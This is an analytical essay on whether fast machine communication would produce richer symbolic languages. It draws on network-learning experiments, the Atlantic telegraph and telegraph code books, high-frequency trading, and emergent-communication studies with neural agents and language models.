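Which network works better also depends on whom people copy. Barkoczi and Galesic show this with simulations in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*. Efficient networks performed better when agents adopted the solution that most of their neighbours used, while inefficient networks performed better when agents copied their best-performing neighbour.

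*Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) may offer the most useful explanation for the takeoff argument. In earlier models, agents could only copy the agents they were connected to. Akçakır and colleagues gave each of 16 simulated agents one of 100 skills, which lets it see some solutions that others can't. An agent can copy its best neighbour, or collaborate by learning which steps its neighbours' skills would reveal from its current position. They ran each version a thousand times.

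When the agents only copied, a line in which each agent was linked only to its immediate neighbours did better than a network linking everyone to everyone. On a complex problem, a fully linked group of copiers even found a worse best solution than the same agents working alone. When the agents only collaborated, the fully linked group did better than the line. But pure collaboration left weaker members with worse solutions because they could not copy better ones. Groups that collaborated first and copied later found good solutions and spread them to their weaker members.

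So near-instant exchange would probably help machines that used it to combine different points of view, if they also had different skills to begin with. It would harm machines that mostly copied the current best answer, and copying is one of the easiest things for a computer to do.

Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, used problems closer to the work that AI systems do. They ran 16 competitions in which data scientists worked on hard statistical modelling problems and adopted a solution only if it was better than their own. The groups with inefficient networks consistently found better solutions. Sixteen competitions is a small sample, but the task was a real technical one, and the result agrees with Derex and Boyd's.

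Machines with fast links don't have to use them all the time. Their designers could split them into teams, keep the teams apart for a while and then let them compare results. A fast network can imitate a slow one, so I think speed should never make a well-managed group worse off. But the gain would then depend partly on knowing when to hold messages back, so speed alone wouldn't produce it.

### What makes a language systematic?

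The remedy game has ready-made ingredients, so it can't show how people invent symbols. In other experiments, people invent a small language in the laboratory. Many of these experiments use iterated learning, in which each participant learns the language from what an earlier participant produced. Researchers have also used this method with neural networks.

In 2015 Simon Kirby and colleagues compared invented languages used by the same pair of people throughout with languages that each pair passed on to a new pair of learners. The languages passed to new learners developed compositional structure, meaning that parts of a word stood for parts of the meaning, as "red" and "square" do in "red square". The pairs who stayed together communicated well, but their words remained mostly separate labels. They didn't need rules because they could remember what they had agreed.

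In 2019, Limor Raviv and colleagues found that groups of eight people created more systematic languages than groups of four, and did so faster. They attribute this to people in larger groups meeting more competing versions of each word. It is hard to remember what every partner says, so simple rules that everyone can guess become more valuable.

These results support part of the takeoff argument, because more partners led to better structure. But in both experiments the structure came from a difficulty: in one, new learners had seen little of the language, and in the other, people had too many variants to remember. Machines with excellent memories that stay in constant contact look more like Kirby's fixed pairs. They could use an enormous list of separate labels, which would give them a large vocabulary with few layers or rules.

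### Language as a way around a limit

The psychologist Thomas Griffiths argues more generally, in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), that limits on time, computation and communication shape human intelligence. People can't copy the contents of one brain into another, so they teach, write things down and divide up work. Language brings them closer to such copying. Griffiths cites earlier work by Kirby and others suggesting that language has compositional structure because people have so little time to pass on what they know.

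Machines can copy data and the results of learning directly, so Griffiths expects they may not need language or teaching. He makes a similar point about computation with the Rubik's cube. A computer can solve any cube in 20 moves or fewer by looking up answers in a gigantic table that contains no concepts. The fastest people need around 50 moves, but their methods fit into a short booklet and rely on concepts and intermediate goals, such as finishing one side first.

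This adds to Lawrence's worry that machines with high-bandwidth channels may never need abstractions like ours, which is a serious problem for premise 2. Griffiths expects language or something like it in machines that must coordinate with limited communication. His example of a machine with human-like limits is a space probe, which has low bandwidth and long delays, whereas the takeoff argument assumes high bandwidth and short delays.

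Griffiths's argument doesn't rule out rich symbols in well-connected machines, since communication is only one of his three limits. Futrell and Hahn (2025), in *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, suggest another possible source of structure. They study predictive information, which measures how much the earlier part of a message helps predict the later part. In their simulations, codes with low predictive information break messages into separate pieces much like words and phrases. Real languages also have less of it than artificial baselines.

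Futrell and Hahn trace this structure to the difficulty of processing a message in sequence. A machine that reads and writes one piece at a time with limited memory might face the same difficulty, which would favor developing words and rules however fast its messages arrived.

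## The telegraph, electronic trading and the delay a fast machine would face

The experiments on human groups suggest that the speed of messages matters mainly relative to how fast a group has new ideas. Machines might speed up both, but probably not equally. Better hardware could keep making them think faster, but no message can travel faster than light, so even our fastest networks would be slow compared with the thinking of a fast enough machine.

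Cannell (2011), in *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, measures this by dividing the delay of a message by the time the sender needs for one step of thought. The result is the delay-to-thought ratio. Cannell takes one step of human thought to be a millisecond, roughly the shortest interval at which a neuron can fire. With his assumptions, the ratios are:

| Situation | Delay | One step of thought | Ratio |
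|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger who takes a month to cross a continent | 1 month | 1 millisecond | 2.6 × 10^9 |
| People using the internet | 200 milliseconds | 1 millisecond | 200 |
| Minds a million times faster | 200 milliseconds | 1 nanosecond | 2 × 10^8 |
| Minds a billion times faster | 200 milliseconds | 1 picosecond | 2 × 10^11 |

A millisecond is a debatable choice, and Cannell admits that it makes people look faster than they are, since even a quick reaction takes about 150 milliseconds. But a longer step would shrink every ratio by the same factor, so the comparisons between rows would not change.

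For a mind a million times faster than ours, light would travel only 300 metres in what felt like one second. A message that takes 200 milliseconds would seem to take about 2.3 days, and five minutes of our time would feel like nine and a half years.

Bandwidth per subjective second also shrinks as a mind speeds up. A gigabit line would bring this mind 1,000 bits per subjective second, still at least ten times the rate of human speech. A mind a billion times faster than ours would get one bit per subjective second, far less than speech. So Lawrence's worry that wide channels remove the motive for compression depends on how fast the machines think. Very fast minds on a gigabit line would have at least as much reason to compress their messages as people do. Adding more lines would increase their bandwidth but wouldn't shorten the delay.

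Some of Cannell's figures for the billionfold case are wrong. He says light travels 300 centimetres per subjective second and 3 centimetres per tick of a 100-gigahertz clock. The correct distances are 30 centimetres and 3 millimetres. He also imagines sending a whole mind of 10^14 bytes across the Atlantic, using all of the 8 trillion bits per second that the cables could carry in 2011. He says this would take about ten seconds, or hundreds of thousands of subjective years. It would take 100 seconds, or about 3,200 subjective years. Even ten seconds would be only about 320 subjective years.

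His main point still holds after these corrections, and the slower light strengthens it. He concludes that the core of a billionfold mind would have to fit inside a desktop computer. But light would need one subjective second to cross a box 30 centimetres wide, so a mind that had to think as a single unit would probably need to be even smaller.

### Would fast machines drift apart?

Cannell thinks the ratio affects whether cultures split or merge. When a message took months, each group developed new ideas and ways of speaking much faster than these could spread to others, so dialects became separate languages. Printing, faster travel and electronic communication lowered the ratio, and he thinks cultures are now converging, though he says this is hard to measure. Minds that thought a million times faster would raise the ratio again and could diverge.

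This matters for premise 3, which requires machines to share enough vocabulary to understand each other. Cannell notes that the Indo-European languages took five or six thousand years to spread and split. A mind running a million times faster than a human one would experience that many years in about two days. If machine languages drifted as much per subjective year as human languages do, groups on different continents could stop understanding each other during a hard takeoff.

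That condition is doubtful, because machines can send each other their dictionaries, which people mostly can't do. The delays would also be much shorter, in subjective terms, than those that split the Indo-European languages. English speakers in Britain and America could still understand each other after two centuries in which letters took weeks to cross the Atlantic.

Bostrom makes a similar point about delay in *Superintelligence*. Light is about a million times faster than a jet, so to a mind running a million times faster than ours, a message to the other side of the world would seem to take about as long as a flight there takes us. Light needs at least 67 milliseconds to travel 20,000 kilometres, so even on a perfect network the message would take at least 18.5 subjective hours. Cannell's delay of 200 milliseconds is three times as long.

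Bostrom proposes that fast minds that work together move into the same building. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), which imagines an economy run by computer emulations of human brains, gives a rule for how close they would have to be. Emulations running at a thousand times human speed could meet comfortably in virtual reality if they were within 15 kilometres of one another. Light covers that distance and back in 0.1 milliseconds, which they would experience as a tenth of a second. By the same rule, minds running at a million times human speed would have to stay within 15 metres, and those running at a billion times human speed within 1.5 centimetres.

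Fast minds could also slow down. Hanson expects emulations to change speed when it suits them, and a reader commenting on *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* objected that an AI whose goals required communication could wait. This is a good answer to the idea that fast minds would find distant conversation unbearable. But a waiting machine would still have to do without the reply until it arrived, although it could work on something else in the meantime.

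Suppose two machines that think a million times as fast as people take turns, each doing what would be an hour of human thinking before sending its result. The thinking takes 3.6 milliseconds by our clocks. If the machines are in the same room, they can take turns almost a million times as fast as two people would. If each message takes 200 milliseconds, a turn lasts 203.6 milliseconds, and the machines spend 98 percent of their time waiting. They still take turns about 18,000 times as fast as the people, or more than 400,000 times a day. So distance would remove most of their speed advantage, but it wouldn't rule out a hard takeoff.

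The drawback of moving closer is that fewer machines fit within reach. Under Hanson's rule, machines that think ten times faster need to be ten times closer together, which leaves them a hundredth of the floor area. Henrich's model of how groups accumulate skill gives a rough idea of the trade-off. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the typical copying loss is five times the variation between copies, and that a million machines start out within reach of one another.

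A tenfold speed-up would leave only 10,000 machines within reach but fit ten rounds of copying into the time of one, and skill would grow about five times as fast. A second tenfold speed-up would leave only 100 machines within reach, and skill would grow only about twice as fast as it did at the start. Machines don't copy skills the way Henrich's learners do, so these numbers aren't a forecast. But they show how, beyond some point, faster thinking could slow the growth of a group's skill if its members needed one another's ideas.

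Neither Bostrom nor Hanson treats fast communication as the main cause of a takeoff. Bostrom thinks shorter delays would allow larger and more closely connected organisations, but he expects better networks of people to produce at most a weak form of superintelligence. Hanson expects an economy of emulations to double every few weeks, mainly because factories could make new workers as quickly as they make other goods. He thinks the speed of the emulations would add little to that growth.

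### The Atlantic cable

The Atlantic telegraph is probably the best historical test of a sudden fall in communication delay. Until July 1866, news between New York and Liverpool crossed the ocean by steamship. Merchants who bought cotton in New York to sell to mill owners in Liverpool therefore had to guess its selling price from old prices. Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, used daily newspapers to work out exactly how old the merchants' news was during the year before the cable opened and the year after.

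| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Average age of the latest news | 10.03 days | 1.31 days |
| Average price gap between Liverpool and New York | 2.56 pence per pound | 1.65 pence per pound |
| Average daily exports from New York to Liverpool | 460 bales | 632 bales |

The price gap fell by 35 percent and its variance by 93 percent. The effect of the telegraph remains when Steinwender controls for cotton supply and shipping costs. These controls matter because the American Civil War had ended only three months before the data begin, and the cotton trade could have been recovering. The timing also supports attributing the change to the telegraph, since the cable worked only on the fifth attempt in almost ten years and nobody could have planned around it. Before the cable, the gap was steadier when ships happened to bring news quickly, and afterwards, prices in the two markets diverged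 again when the cable broke down.

Steinwender estimates that the telegraph's benefit was worth 8 percent of the yearly value of American cotton exports. That is a lot of money, but a modest gain for news that travelled almost eight times as fast. The cotton still crossed the ocean by ship, and a merchant who already knew yesterday's price in Liverpool had little more to gain from faster news. The result looks like the one-off gain that Amdahl's law predicts when only one part of a job speeds up.

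Cotton futures, which are contracts to deliver cotton at a later date for a price agreed now, came a little later and are a more promising case for the takeoff argument. Once news travelled faster than cotton, merchants could sell a cargo while it was still at sea, and Steinwender cites accounts that link the cable to the rise of futures. Futures were a new concept with a name that traders on both sides of the ocean understood, and they may well exist because of lower latency, so they support premise 2.

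But transatlantic futures trading began only in 1868 or 1869, and organised exchanges for it followed in the 1870s. Although the cable cut the delay immediately, people took two or three years to invent a concept that used the extra speed. Machines might do this faster, but probably because they would think faster, not communicate faster. Steinwender's data stop in 1867, so they can't show whether futures sped up the next financial invention.

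Minds running a million times faster than ours would face a delay of 2.3 subjective days, which is much closer to the cable's 1.3 days than to the steamship's ten. They would be nearly as well connected as the cotton merchants of 1866, who ran a common market. Cannell instead puts them in the same position as the Roman Empire or America before the Civil War.

### A dictionary at both ends

The telegraph also led people to design compressed vocabularies in the form of code books, in which a single word stood for a phrase or a whole sentence. A traveller using one such book could send "GULLIBLE" to report that customs had seized the baggage.

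Bellovin's *Compression, Correction, Confidentiality, and Comprehension* describes a collection of telegraph code books. The earliest code book, from 1845, was mainly meant for secrecy, but later ones were mostly meant to save money. In 1866, a transatlantic telegram cost $100 for twenty words, or $5 a word. By 1890, the price between London and New York had fallen to 25 cents a word, according to McVey's *telegraphic codes and message practice*.

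McVey gives an example from a grain traders' code of 1896. The code word "addag" gave a price, and "iduce" gave the quantity, the type of wheat and the month of shipment. Joined as "addagiduce", they made an offer that would have taken about 23 words to write out. At 25 cents a word, the code saved $5.50. Another code book published that year sold for $5, so the savings from two such telegrams could have paid for copies for both the sender and the recipient.

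The sender and recipient did both need a copy of the code, which is premise 3 in its simplest form. Some firms compiled private codes for themselves and their regular correspondents. The *directory of code scans and transcriptions* lists one, by the London grain firm Borrowman, Phillipps & Co., that had reached its third edition by 1873. Recipients also needed to know the business. In one code, the same word could mean 41 cases, 41 bales or 41 ounces, depending on which goods the sender meant.

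Even two people with the same codebook could misunderstand each other. Bellovin describes how a wool trader named Primrose sent his agent a telegram containing "BAY", their private code for "I have bought". The telegraph company transmitted it as "BUY". The agent read this as ordinary English and bought more wool, which cost Primrose $20,000. He sued the company and lost in the US Supreme Court.

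To catch such errors, later code makers left gaps between their code words, for the same reason the balls in Witkowski's simulation couldn't overlap. The compilers of the Acme code of 1923 claimed that any two of its 100,000 five-letter words differed by at least two letters. The code used fewer than one in a hundred of the possible five-letter strings, so a single wrong letter would usually produce a word that wasn't in the book.

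### Did price or speed produce the codes?

The code words people chose suggest that price was the main motive. In 1903, international rules counted up to ten letters as one chargeable word if they could be pronounced in one of eight languages. Code makers responded by designing five-letter words that senders could join in pairs and pay for as one. A joined pair has as many letters as two separate words, so joining them saved money but little or no transmission time.

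Some code makers earned their living by reducing firms' telegram bills. A period account in *telegraphic codes and message practice* describes a Londoner named Payne, who studied a firm's business, wrote a code to fit it, and took a percentage of the savings as his fee. Using the codes took extra time, because someone had to look up every word before the message was sent and again after it arrived.

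The price of a telegram fell twentyfold between 1866 and 1890, yet McVey writes that new codes appeared at an accelerating pace as the cables spread, and Bellovin, in *Financial Cryptography in the Telegraph Era*, puts their peak in the 1920s. This fits the rule that a symbol is worth coining once it has enough uses. Cheaper telegrams meant that each use of a code saved less money, but they also brought many more users and messages.

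The codes later disappeared, which McVey attributes to better cables, automatic switching and other improvements that made long messages cheap and reliable. So cheaper communication first encouraged people to build compressed vocabularies and later made them pointless. Premise 2 seems to hold over part of the range of communication costs but fail at the low end, where well-connected machines would be if they thought no faster than people.

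The code books' symbols were also more complex by some measures than by others. The books had large vocabularies and some useful rules of combination. According to *Codes*, those that joined half-words allowed more than a billion variations. But code books had almost no layers of definition, because a code word normally unpacked straight into plain language. The phrases came from what merchants and travellers already said, so the books made existing ideas cheaper to send. The cotton futures contract, which was a new idea, didn't need a code book.

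Faster messages didn't make the vocabulary change quickly either. The ABC code, one of the best-known general codes, first appeared in 1873. Its sixth edition came out in 1920 and its seventh in 1936. Messages crossed the ocean in a day or less, but updating the vocabulary took years because someone had to compile, print and sell a new book. Machines could send an updated dictionary in a fraction of a second, so they wouldn't face this delay, but someone or something would still have to decide which new entries were worth having.

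### Trading in milliseconds

Electronic trading is closer to the case the takeoff argument describes. Computers have exchanged orders and prices within thousandths of a second for about two decades, and a great deal of money goes to whoever is fastest. If near-instant exchange by itself tended to produce richer symbols, trading would be a good place to see it.

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) studied two investments that track the same index of American shares, a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in and around New York. Their prices should move together, but over a few thousandths of a second they don't. If the futures contract goes up first, a fast computer can sell it and buy the fund before the fund's price catches up. Profiting from a price difference between markets in this way is called arbitrage.

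According to the Richmond Fed's account of the study, the median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. Light takes about 4 milliseconds to get from Chicago to New York, so there wasn't much delay left to remove. Although traders had become almost fourteen times faster, the profit available from each opportunity stayed about the same and still went to whoever came first.

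The benefits of faster communication seem to have changed a great deal since the telegraph. The telegraph removed nearly nine days of delay, which narrowed the cotton price gap and increased trade, while removing 90 milliseconds from electronic trading mostly affected who collected the profit. Faster traders do correct price gaps sooner, but it is hard to see who, apart from other fast traders, needs a share price to be right 90 milliseconds earlier.

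Budish and colleagues want exchanges to slow down by matching orders in batches, for example every tenth of a second, so that traders would compete on price instead of speed. In a letter to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an American regulator, they argue that continuous trading rests on the false assumption that computers and communications are infinitely fast, and that batches would make small crashes less likely. Holding messages back also sometimes helped in the experiments on human groups, although for a different reason.

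Message formats don't appear to have become richer as trading became faster. In FIX, the industry's general standard, orders are labelled fields of text. For their fastest data, exchanges use leaner formats such as Nasdaq's ITCH, whose short binary messages report, for example, that someone has added or cancelled an order. Engineers write the specifications, and the trading programs don't add new terms during trading. The judgement that formats haven't become richer is based only on how they work, and counting message types over the years would be a better test.

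Keeping the messages simple saves time. A receiver that has to act within a millionth of a second can't spend long unpacking a complicated symbol, and a fixed layout puts each number in a known place. This counts against premise 2, because pressure for speed may favour symbols that are quick to read over symbols that carry a lot of meaning.

But trading is an imperfect test, because the programs compete, and a firm that finds a useful new concept has a strong reason to keep it secret. The programs' job is also narrow, and there may be little to say about an order beyond its price, size and direction. Machines that worked together on open-ended problems would have more to gain from a shared language. So trading shows that fast exchange isn't enough to produce one, but leaves open what cooperating machines would do.

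### Is the network or the model slower?

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model that writes 1,000 tokens per second could write 200 tokens, or about 150 words, while it waits for a 200-millisecond round trip. Some models are faster. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* discusses a 2025 demonstration in which a 70-billion-parameter Llama model ran at 1,500 tokens per second on hardware from the chip company Cerebras. That model could write 300 tokens during the same wait.

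If a token counts as one step of thought, the model's delay-to-thought ratio is 300, close to Cannell's ratio of 200 for people on the internet, though a token and the firing of a neuron are hardly the same kind of step. The model also writes about 400 times as fast as a person comfortably speaks. By either measure, it is far slower than a mind a million times faster than a person's, for which messages would seem to take days.

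Within a data centre, the network matters even less. Light in glass fibre takes about five microseconds per kilometre, so a round trip through a very large building takes around ten microseconds. Switches and software add to this, but a generous allowance of 500 microseconds would still be less than the time the model needs to write one token.

Suppose one model writes a 600-token message to another, which takes 400 milliseconds at 1,500 tokens per second:

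| Where the receiver is | Writing | Network delay | Speed-up if the delay vanished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same data centre | 400 ms | 0.5 ms | 1.001 times |
| Other side of the world | 400 ms | 200 ms | 1.5 times |

So the model is slower than the network in both cases, and far slower in the first. Over long distances, the network becomes the slower part if the message has fewer than 300 tokens. The table leaves out the time the receiver takes to read the message and think about it. Including that time would make the network a smaller share of the total delay.

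Faster hardware will change these numbers, but within a data centre a model would have to produce more than 1.2 million tokens per second, 800 times the speed of the 2025 demonstration, to write the 600 tokens in less time than a 500-microsecond delay. Models in the same building therefore already get nearly all the benefit that low latency can give them. The comparison is different when models exchange what they learn in training, because producing an update can take far longer than sending a message.

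Bandwidth isn't scarce for language models either, so it gives them no reason to compress what they say. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of about 130,000 takes 17 bits, so a model writing 1,500 tokens per second produces at most about 25,500 bits per second. A gigabit line could carry the output of about 39,000 such models at once.

*LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* argues that much higher speeds are physically possible. It suggests that specialised chips, smaller models and shorter reasoning could cut the time for a programming task from 1.5 seconds to about 10 milliseconds. A model could then write and run a program in less time than a signal takes to reach a distant computer and return. It could use the wait to prepare answers to the most likely replies. This is speculation, and the essay questions whether anyone would need programs that quickly.

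The essay suggests that a model with a giant vocabulary could write a whole program in a handful of tokens, and so finish sooner. This bears directly on premise 2. As in the earlier defence of that premise, the pressure to compress would come from the work of producing symbols rather than sending them. But the essay expects a programming language designed for such a model to have a huge standard library and little abstraction. It would have many more words than today's languages but probably fewer layers, and the case for explosive growth depends on the layers.

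## Neural agents that invent their own signals

Research on emergent communication tests premise 2 more directly than trading programs do, because trading programs exchange messages almost instantly but use a vocabulary that engineers fix in advance. In emergent communication, artificial agents start with meaningless symbols and work out how to use them while learning a task together. If free and fast exchange tends to make symbols more complex, it should do so in these experiments.

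### The Lewis signalling game

Most of these experiments use a version of a game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. A round goes like this:

1. The sender sees an object.
2. It sends a message made of symbols that have no meaning at the start.
3. The receiver, which can't see what the sender saw, reads the message and guesses the object.
4. If the guess is right, both get a reward, and training makes both more likely to do the same again.

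Suppose the objects are a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square, and the symbols are A and B. If each message is a single symbol, there are only two messages for four objects, so even perfect players are right only half the time. With two symbols per message, there are four messages (AA, AB, BA and BB), one for each object. At first the receiver is right a quarter of the time by luck. If it guesses "blue circle" when the sender has sent AB for a blue circle, both players become a little more likely to use AB that way, and after enough rounds they have a complete code.

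There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to match the four messages to the four objects. Eight of these codes are compositional, meaning that each position encodes one attribute. The first symbol might give the colour and the second the shape. In the other 16, what a symbol means depends on the symbol next to it. All 24 earn the same reward, so the game doesn't favour the compositional ones. Compositional codes also become rarer as the game grows. With ten colours, ten shapes and ten symbols, only about one perfect two-symbol code in 10^144 is compositional.

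### What happened to Facebook's negotiation bots

The most famous machine language came from a Facebook experiment, not a Lewis game. In 2017 many outlets ran stories like The Week's *Facebook shuts down experiment after AI invents own language*, and some readers took them to mean that the researchers had ended the experiment out of fear.

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained a model to bargain over books, hats and balls. Each side was given only its own values for the items. The model first learned to imitate 5,808 human dialogues, then practised against a copy of itself to win more points. When both copies kept learning, their language drifted away from English. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explained that they were not rewarded for sticking to English.

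The researchers fixed this by freezing one copy and mixing in regular training on the human dialogues. According to The Independent, they wanted bots that could talk to people and had not panicked.

The drifted language wasn't impressive either. BOOM's *How the story of Facebook shutting its AI*, a fact-check of the press coverage, quotes a bot saying that balls "have zero to me" and then repeating "to me" over and over. The bots couldn't coin new words, because they chose every word from a fixed list taken from the human dialogues. The published results come from bots that still spoke English. After practice, these bots beat the model trained only to imitate people by an average of 7.1 points to 4.2, but lost to people by 4.3 to 5.0. The case shows that language drifts when nobody rewards keeping it stable, but gives no evidence that the drift made the bots more capable.

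### Long messages when length is free

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues tested compression in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019) by having pairs of neural networks play the Lewis game with 1,000 objects. The most common object came up 1,000 times as often as the rarest, which roughly imitates how often people use different words. Human languages tend to give common things short names, but the networks gave the most common objects the longest messages. Nearly all the messages were close to the limit of 30 symbols.

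With an alphabet of 40 symbols, the average lengths, weighted by how often each object came up, were:

| Code | Average length |
|---|---|
| Shortest possible | 2.29 |
| English words | 3.68 |
| Networks that paid for each symbol | 7.22 |
| Random typing | 21.30 |
| Networks that paid nothing | 29.40 |

The receiver seems to be the cause. Even before training, receiver networks' responses to long messages differed more from one another than their responses to short ones, which made the long messages easier to tell apart. Training did not push the sender toward shorter messages, since extra symbols did not reduce its reward. When Chaabouni and colleagues subtracted a small amount from the reward for each symbol used, the common objects got shorter messages. But training then took longer and failed more often, and with a strong enough penalty the networks never learned to communicate.

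Each pair in this experiment trained on 1.28 billion rounds, which would take a person about 400 years at ten seconds a round. The successful pairs identified more than 99 percent of the objects, but their messages were eight times as long as English words. Fast exchange therefore produced a code that worked but didn't compress anything, which counts against the simplest form of premise 2. However, these were small networks of an old type, and newer ones might behave differently.

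### Do codes need parts?

Besides short messages, a good language has parts that combine, and many researchers expected agents to need such a compositional code before they could describe anything new.

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, tested whether agents could describe new combinations of attributes, such as colour and shape. Each object had two to four attributes. They trained the agents on 90 percent of the possible combinations and tested them on the rest. When the set of objects was large and varied enough, the agents described new combinations almost perfectly. But agents with more compositional codes weren't reliably better at this, and compositionality was significantly correlated with success on new combinations in only 4 of 141 settings.

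In one setting, objects had two attributes with 100 possible values each. A list of names for them would need 10,000 entries, while a compositional code needs only 200. Some agents scored above 98 percent on new objects with a code that rated 0.02 out of 1 on one measure of compositionality, and others did equally well with a code that rated 0.72. The low-rated code can't have been a plain list, because a list has no names for new objects. It must have followed rules of some sort, but not ones that use a separate symbol for each attribute. This makes symbol complexity harder to measure, since a code can combine symbols by rich rules that people don't recognise.

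The one advantage of compositional codes was that new agents learned them more easily, even when those agents had a different design. Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that agents don't develop compositional codes just because they need to describe new things, but that a code that happens to be compositional is more likely to survive. Kharitonov, who also worked on that study, is more sceptical. *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (Kharitonov, 2020) describes tasks on which agents learned non-compositional codes as quickly or more quickly.

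If the advantage is real, it matters most to machines that keep communicating with new partners. Two machines that only talked to each other could manage with an irregular private code, much as the fixed pairs of people in Kirby's experiments managed with separate labels.

### Bigger groups and harder tasks

The objects in these games were artificial and the groups tiny, so a larger scale might change the results. *Emergent Communication at Scale* (Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues, 2022) used photographs and had the receiver pick the right one from as many as 1,024. Senders filled ten places with symbols from a set of 20, which allowed about ten trillion different messages.

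Harder training made the agents more accurate. On a test with 1,024 photographs, agents trained with 64 choices got 87.4 percent right, those trained with 256 got 93.3 percent, and those trained with 1,024 got 96.1 percent. A test with only 16 choices was too easy to show these differences, and all the agents scored above 99.7 percent.

Larger populations brought little or no consistent improvement, unlike in Raviv's experiments with people. *Revisiting Populations in Multiagent Communication* mentions several other negative results. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication*, suspect that the simulated agents were too similar. People differ in habits and learning speed, but a population of identical networks is more like one network repeated many times. Making the agents differ restored part of the benefit of larger populations.

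Chaabouni and colleagues got better results from large groups by letting receivers vote on the answer and having weaker senders imitate the best one. Copying the leader hurt Derex and Boyd's students because they needed two separate lines of discovery, but a sender in this game only needs a code that works.

Several pressures seem to produce compact or regular codes. Penalising agents for each symbol they use shortens their messages. New learners favour codes with regular parts, and researchers can create this pressure by periodically replacing trained receivers with untrained ones, which is iterated learning for neural networks. Varied tasks stop agents from relying on tricks that suit only a few objects. Limited memory should help too, because an agent that can't store 10,000 names has to find something like the 200-part code. Researchers before 2022 restricted their agents' capacity for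 this reason, but restrictions can easily go too far. In the 2020 study, agents that could describe new objects needed, on average, at least six times as many possible messages as there were objects before they could learn a code at all.

Fast communication isn't one of these pressures. It may weaken the first, because each symbol takes little time to send, but it could strengthen the effect of new learners by letting a machine talk to thousands of different partners a day.

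### When language models make up words

Unlike those networks, which started from nothing, a language model already knows several human languages, so we might expect it to build new ones more cleverly. In *Searching for Structure*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024) gave pairs of Llama 3 models random made-up words for groups of one, two or three coloured shapes, and let them play a Lewis game for four rounds of 30 turns.

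The models understood each other about 70 percent of the time in the first round and 75 percent later, which wasn't a significant improvement. But their words became more systematic. In the most structured language, "ginupepi" meant two of a certain shape and "ginupitite" meant three of it. The messages also grew longer, whereas people playing such games usually shorten theirs.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues then passed the languages down chains of eight generations, with each new pair learning some of the words the previous pair had produced. The languages became much easier to learn, apparently in part because they contained fewer different words. The share of unique signals fell from 71 to 52 percent. "Ginupitite" shows how this can happen, because even in the first generation the models used it whether the shapes were orange, green or blue. A language that drops colour is easier to learn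 but can express less, so new learners don't guarantee a richer language unless something also penalizes ambiguity.

The researchers suspect that memory limits put no pressure on the models, because the whole vocabulary fitted easily into the text they could process at once. Griffiths raised the same difficulty about machines in general.

### Agreeing on a name

Premise 3 requires a whole population to share its symbols, not just a pair. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested this with groups of 24 language-model agents. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters as a "name". They gained points if their letters matched and lost points otherwise. The agents remembered only their last five turns and didn't know that they belonged to a group.

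With three of the four models, the whole group had settled on one letter by about the 15th round. Groups of 200 took about as many rounds as groups of 24, which supports premise 3. It suggests that a large population could agree on a new term quickly with nobody in charge, and faster messages would shorten each round.

Ashery and colleagues also found that a minority could overturn the agreement. They added agents that always used a different name, and once there were enough of them, all the others switched to it. The number needed depended on the model and on the name, because the models were more likely to choose some letters than others. In a fast network, a few faulty or malicious machines might therefore change what a symbol means for all the others.

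We can't learn about growth in symbol complexity from this experiment, because the agents could only choose from the letters they were given. They began with ten names in use, ended with one, and kept it indefinitely when left alone.

### Shorthand under a token budget

In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe one of ten pictures so that another copy could pick it out. When GPT-4o was limited to one word, it often made one up, such as "Surfdog" for a photograph. For flags, 46 percent of its one-word descriptions were new words. That figure dropped to zero when it was allowed two words, which left room for ordinary ones.

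A model could invent words and still fail to communicate. A model called Pixtral made up new words for flags 75 percent of the time, but its partner was right in only 9 percent of rounds, which is no better than chance. Qwen2-VL made up no words and succeeded in 70 percent of rounds.

The results were better when the researchers told GPT-4o to design a concise language first and share it with the receiver. With about ten characters per flag, the receiver was right 89 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for ordinary English. However, the researchers had asked for the language and set the length limit. Carmeli and colleagues also cite work by Vaduguru and others in which repeated play produced efficient conventions only if training rewarded short messages as well as success.

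*When LLMs Develop Languages* (Pei, Huang and Wang, 2026) comes closest to the process the takeoff argument describes. The researchers show a model some solved problems and ask it to invent about a hundred compact notations for reasoning, each with its own symbols, grammar and rules of use. The model then solves new problems in these notations. The researchers keep the shortest correct solutions, ask the model to improve or combine the notations used in them, and repeat. When a new question arrives, the model chooses which notation to use.

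Here are some of the results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model:

| Test | Tokens in ordinary language | Tokens in invented notation | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 243 | 89 | 90.9% → 91.2% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 878 | 257 | 87.2% → 86.8% |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 1,085 | 228 | 49.1% → 47.7% |
| AIME (harder competition maths) | 4,234 | 2,361 | 46.1% → 43.7% |

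The paper claims a three- to sixfold reduction in tokens, and two of these four tests fall in that range. The notation helped least on AIME, the hardest of the maths tests, where a more powerful language would have been most useful. It saved less than half the tokens there and lowered accuracy by 2.4 points.

The token counts also leave out the instructions for each notation, which are 500 to 2,000 tokens long. The notation saves 154 tokens on a school maths problem, so a model that had to reread even the shortest instructions each time would read more tokens than it saved. This may still be worthwhile, because models read much faster than they write and a system can store the processed instructions for reuse. Pei and colleagues give a separate measure that accounts for this.

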